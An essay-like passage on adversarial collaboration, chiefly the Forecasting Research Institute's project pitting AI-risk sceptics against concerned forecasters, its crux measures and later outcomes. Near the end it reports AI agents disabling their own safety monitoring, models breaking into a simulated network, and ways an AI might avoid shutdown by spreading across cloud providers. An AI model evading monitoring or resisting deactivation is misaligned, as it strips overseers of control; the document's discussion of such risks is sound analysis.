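A later dispute, about income and happiness, ended more neatly. Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had questioned people through their phones at random moments, reported that it keeps rising. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers reanalysed the 2021 data and found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy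 people, a pattern Killingsworth had missed. Kahneman and Deaton's questions had been too easy to answer cheerfully, so the answers separated unhappy people from the rest but didn't separate fairly happy people from very happy ones.

The method can also show that a disputed effect is small. Psychologists have long argued over whether conservatives, or extremists on both sides, are slower than other people to change their beliefs when they see evidence. *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025) brought together supporters of the rival theories. In two studies of about 6,000 Americans, conservatism and extremism were both associated with slightly more rigid beliefs, but the links were so weak that the researchers warned against broad claims about either.

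Few participants in adversarial collaborations abandon their theory. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar who said it was complicated wrote, "Each theory has evolved a bit."

Designing a test that both sides accept takes a lot of work, and language models may be able to help. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues tried using them to organise the evidence, structure the debate and suggest experiments to scientists who disagreed about how much members of minorities stand out. One possible advantage of a model's suggestion is that neither side has to accept a test its opponent thought of.

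### The tournament that came first

The institute tried the method on AI because an earlier attempt at persuasion had failed. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or climate, and the others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then in teams, and tried to persuade each other. The organisers could score short-term forecasts against events, but distant questions would be settled too late for prizes, so on those they rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also rewarded good explanations. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For any AI catastrophe, including those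 short of extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

Some readers blamed the format, saying that people had drifted away from the discussions, that too few participants could make a strong case for worrying about AI, and that nobody can learn a new subject while forecasting dozens of others. The 2023 project was partly a test of these explanations.

### Eleven people on each side

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk worked together. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other people who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the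 project and is a major funder of AI safety work, recommended some of them.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive and questioned specialists in AI risk. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, usually with a moderator, they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes.

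| | Median hours spent | Median estimate at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five sceptics raised theirs, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error. But three of the six concerned participants credited their change to events outside the project. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI than the three had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30% partly for that reason. The project had no comparison group that spent the same two months without discussion, so the arguments may have changed people's estimates even less than the table suggests.

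Some of the smaller changes show how people settle on such numbers. One sceptic doubled a tiny estimate because most other people's were higher, moving towards an all-things-considered view. Another told a colleague that there was perhaps an even chance of changing the estimate within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then realised this was a reason to raise it at once, and multiplied it by ten.

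Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments. Many sceptics stressed that a long series of things would have to go wrong before everyone died, while many concerned participants said that a long series of things would have to go right for people to survive. Both arguments multiply probabilities, and the result depends mostly on which outcome one treats as the default. If extinction needs five independent failures and each has a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. If survival needs five independent successes and each has an 80% chance, the risk is about 67%.

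A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' account of the other side's case omitted this argument about survival, although the concerned group had listed it first. So the two groups understood each other well, but with an important gap.

### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute. The organisers wanted cruxes that would be answered by 2030. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas, and everyone spent roughly ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising questions. Four questions got about an hour each. For every question, people estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the risk of catastrophe they would expect if it were.

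A good crux is a question that could realistically go either way and whose answer would make a difference to people's estimates. The organisers measured this in two ways. The "value of information" is how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. The "value of discrimination" is how much closer the answer should bring two people's estimates.

The question that did best on the second measure was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources effectively and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The report works through the answers of a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom it calls Blake and Yael.

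Blake put the chance of the finding at 15% and Yael at 31.5%. The organisers combined the two figures by converting them to odds and taking the geometric mean, which gives 22.2%. They measured disagreement with the log score, which rewards forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The disagreement is the points Blake would gain by adopting Yael's estimate if Yael is right, plus the points Yael would gain by adopting Blake's if Blake is right. For estimates p and q, it equals (p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q), with logarithms to base 10.

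| | Blake's estimate of the risk | Yael's estimate | Gap in points | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If there is a finding (weight 22.2%) | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If there is none (weight 77.8%) | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
| Expected | | | 21.7 | 0.466 |

The score falls by about 5.3%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the gap and report that it would shrink by 1.2 points, but weighting the two gaps directly gives 1.0 point. Either way, the best question that 22 people found in two months would reduce this pair's disagreement by about a twentieth.

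The finding would push Blake and Yael further apart. They converge on average because there will probably be no finding, and Yael would then worry less. Even this convergence depends on giving some weight to Blake's view. By Yael's own figures, Yael's forecasts after the two possible answers average out to exactly 22.9%, the current forecast, because someone who expects to become less worried should already be less worried.

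The same rule applies to the sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. So they will think even a very good question is unlikely to change their estimate much.

### The best cruxes and the worst

The table gives the medians for six of the questions. Each column's medians are calculated separately, so the figures in a row may not fit together exactly.

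| By 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group reports the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
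| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| An AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 33% | 26% / 21% | 19% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The organisers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, for a total of 121 pairs. The METR question, counting both its quick and longer versions, was the best crux for 49 pairs, and no other question was best for more than seven. It did well because nearly all the sceptics agreed that such a finding would be bad news. They distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration.

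Apart from a question about economic growth up to 2070, the most informative questions for each side were about whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned would become much less worried if leading alignment researchers did, while the median sceptic wouldn't react at all, so that question would be expected to widen the disagreement. Participants may have assumed that people whose judgement they trust would change their minds only if there were good evidence, and probably didn't mean that they would copy their peers. But each side doubted that a change of mind on the other side would be a sign of good evidence.

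Some popular topics made no difference to how likely the median person on either side thought extinction was. These included whether the American economy would grow by more than 4% a year, whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before releasing them, and whether concern about AI would divide the political parties.

These answers are fragile. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters, the second worse than the first. When the concerned participants had ten minutes to answer, their median estimate was that the risk would rise to 37% if this happened. When they had an hour, their median was 17%, below their starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. With only 11 people on each side, most questions could also have ranked differently with another group.

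### A thousand years instead of eighty

The most surprising result came from one participant's suggestion to ask about longer periods and outcomes less extreme than extinction. The organisers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
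|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the concerned forecasters put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. They disagreed much more about what would come next. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450 and three of them said never.

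The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. They thought that a few important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, that robots might improve more slowly than software, and that killing everyone would be hard. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision, while the concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

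Part of the agreement comes from how the question was worded, because adding more kinds of harm and nine more centuries was bound to raise the sceptics' figure. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast events a thousand years away, since most research on forecasting skill covers periods of up to about two years. But the answers show that the label "sceptic" was misleading. Several sceptics called even a 1% risk high, and one said that both 1% and 25% were "too damn high" and should lead to the same policies.

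In December 2025 the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the research, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. It reported the same conclusions, that neither side had changed its long-term estimates and that the two sides differed less over longer periods. The 2024 report's subtitle referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, while the article's subtitle mentions only its "limits".

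### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers, and the institute checked whether either group had been better at predicting them. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to four results that AI later achieved: three scores on standard tests for language models and a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad for school students.

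| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030. The experts, who were more worried about AI, looked more accurate on these four results, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about green technology. For 2024, superforecasters had predicted a price of $4.50 a kilogram for hydrogen made with renewable electricity and experts $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters did no better than simple predictions that nothing would change or that current trends would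 continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

Participants' accuracy on these questions was also not linked to their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were about as worried as the least accurate quarter, so nobody can yet settle the dispute over extinction by pointing to a better record.

AI's unexpectedly fast progress weakens the sceptics' argument that new technology usually takes longer than enthusiasts expect. It weakens their other arguments less, because we can't infer from a model winning a mathematics medal early whether AI will want to harm people or whether anyone could stop it.

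### Two of the cruxes have nearly been answered

Several of the 2023 questions look different at the end of 2026. One asked whether AI would be responsible for solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported in September 2026 (*"Why would you ruin your career?"*) that OpenAI had published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, but Buckmaster's own work on the problem also relied heavily on AI.

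The sceptics had given this a 20% chance, and the concerned group 10%. But neither side had expected it to matter much, and the median sceptic had said it would make almost no difference. So if the participants were right about themselves, an event that would have astonished most people in 2023 should leave their disagreement about where it was.

The forecasters who were concerned about AI risk may not have predicted well what would change their minds. They had said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but several of them lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers were paying attention to AI.

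AI has also almost caught up with expert forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points a year before the spring 2026 round. The concerned forecasters had said that AI beating superforecasters would raise their risk estimate by about five percentage points, and the sceptics had said it would double theirs, to 0.2%.

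The METR question runs until the end of 2030, and the evidence on it is partial. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, unaided, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network every time they completed an attempt. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened its safety monitoring. These cases involve breaking into computers and escaping supervision, which a model would need to do to survive on its own, but they don't show a model copying itself and resisting shutdown in the outside world.

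It isn't clear what would count as an AI "avoiding being deactivated". A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the phrase could mean renting space from several cloud companies, so that other copies take over when one is shut down. It could also mean infiltrating well-guarded private computing centres, which is much harder. On the easier reading, an AI could do this well before 2030. A sceptic who had the harder reading in mind might then not change their forecast, and the two sides would disagree about the crux as well as the risk.

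### Common ground in print

Two widely read accounts of the future of AI came out in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and soon far surpasses people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did. In November 2025 the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a list of points of agreement that Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind *AI 2027*.

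They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that most existing tests of AI would soon become too easy, and that AI might still fail at everyday tasks. They wrote that people should not let AI control critical systems or make important decisions, because nobody had yet solved alignment. They supported outside audits, public reporting by AI companies, and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry. They also thought that a secret, rapid burst of AI improving itself would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

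The most useful points of agreement were that AI will be a normal technology until it reaches "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do everything people can, and that strong AGI would not be normal if someone built and deployed it in the near future. The two sides had been using the word "AI" for different systems. Once they said which system they meant, much of their remaining disagreement was about when strong AGI will arrive and how quickly its effects would spread.

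Nobody in the exchange had to adopt a middle position. Kokotajlo still expected a radical break and Kapoor still didn't, but both could support audits for their own reasons. A legislator who read the list would therefore learn which measures don't depend on who is right. However, the list leaves out the hardest choices, which concern measures that only one side wants, such as halting the development of more powerful systems.

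Kapoor and Narayanan developed their position further with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast, but argue that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how capable the systems are. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They want to reform institutions, and think that making society more resilient is the most neglected defence.

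The three writers reached this middle position by separating how capable AI becomes from how fast society changes, two dimensions that fit the word "quadrant", rather than by averaging the other two positions. Like Buterin's d/acc, it adds an option that people can support without first agreeing on the risk. Someone who expects superintelligence soon will reply that resilient institutions won't help much against it, and the essay's case depends partly on superintelligence not arriving soon, or not arriving suddenly.

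### Whether persuasion was the point

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote of the 2023 project that if a long argument about the future fails to move a group of intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. The sceptics also had little to lose by admitting they were wrong, unlike people who have devoted their careers to preventing a catastrophe.

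The sceptics mostly kept their views after spending a median of 80 hours on the project, and that deserves some weight. But their good records came from forecasts about the next year or two, and a later check found that superforecasters had given less than a 10% chance to the progress that AI made. The concerned participants also heard the other side's best arguments and mostly kept their views, so if a failure to persuade counts against an argument, it counts against the arguments of both sides.

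Agreement would not have proved success either, since people can converge on a worse answer, as they did on the length of the Swiss-Italian border. If the two sides had met at 5%, we still would not know whether 5% was better than 0.12% or 20%. They might have agreed only because they were tired or wanted to be polite.

The organisers' main answer to the criticism is that finding out where people disagree is a result in itself, and they are mostly right. The project showed that the sceptics had heard the case for worrying and thought AI would eventually match people. The dispute was about how soon that would happen, whether AI would develop dangerous goals, and how far to trust reasoning that nobody has yet been able to test. Everyone also said what they believed, with reasons and a number, so readers can tell a sceptic who puts the risk at 2% from one who puts it at 0.0001%.

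But the cruxes explain only part of the disagreement. The best one accounts for about a twentieth of it, and Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the rest to differences in "worldview", which is close to saying that they don't know. Killingsworth and Kahneman could explain their whole dispute because they had thousands of people's answers to reanalyse, but no such data exist for human extinction. Another forum reader suggested that the two sides may not reason differently in general. Anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, while anyone who doubts the prediction can point to history. The institute could test this by giving the same people a dispute in which the sceptics of AI risk predict a break with the past.

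The project also produced a dated record of what each person said would change their mind, which most arguments about AI lack. For example, if METR and similar groups have found nothing by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate should be 19.4%. Anyone can then check whether it is, and if not, ask why.
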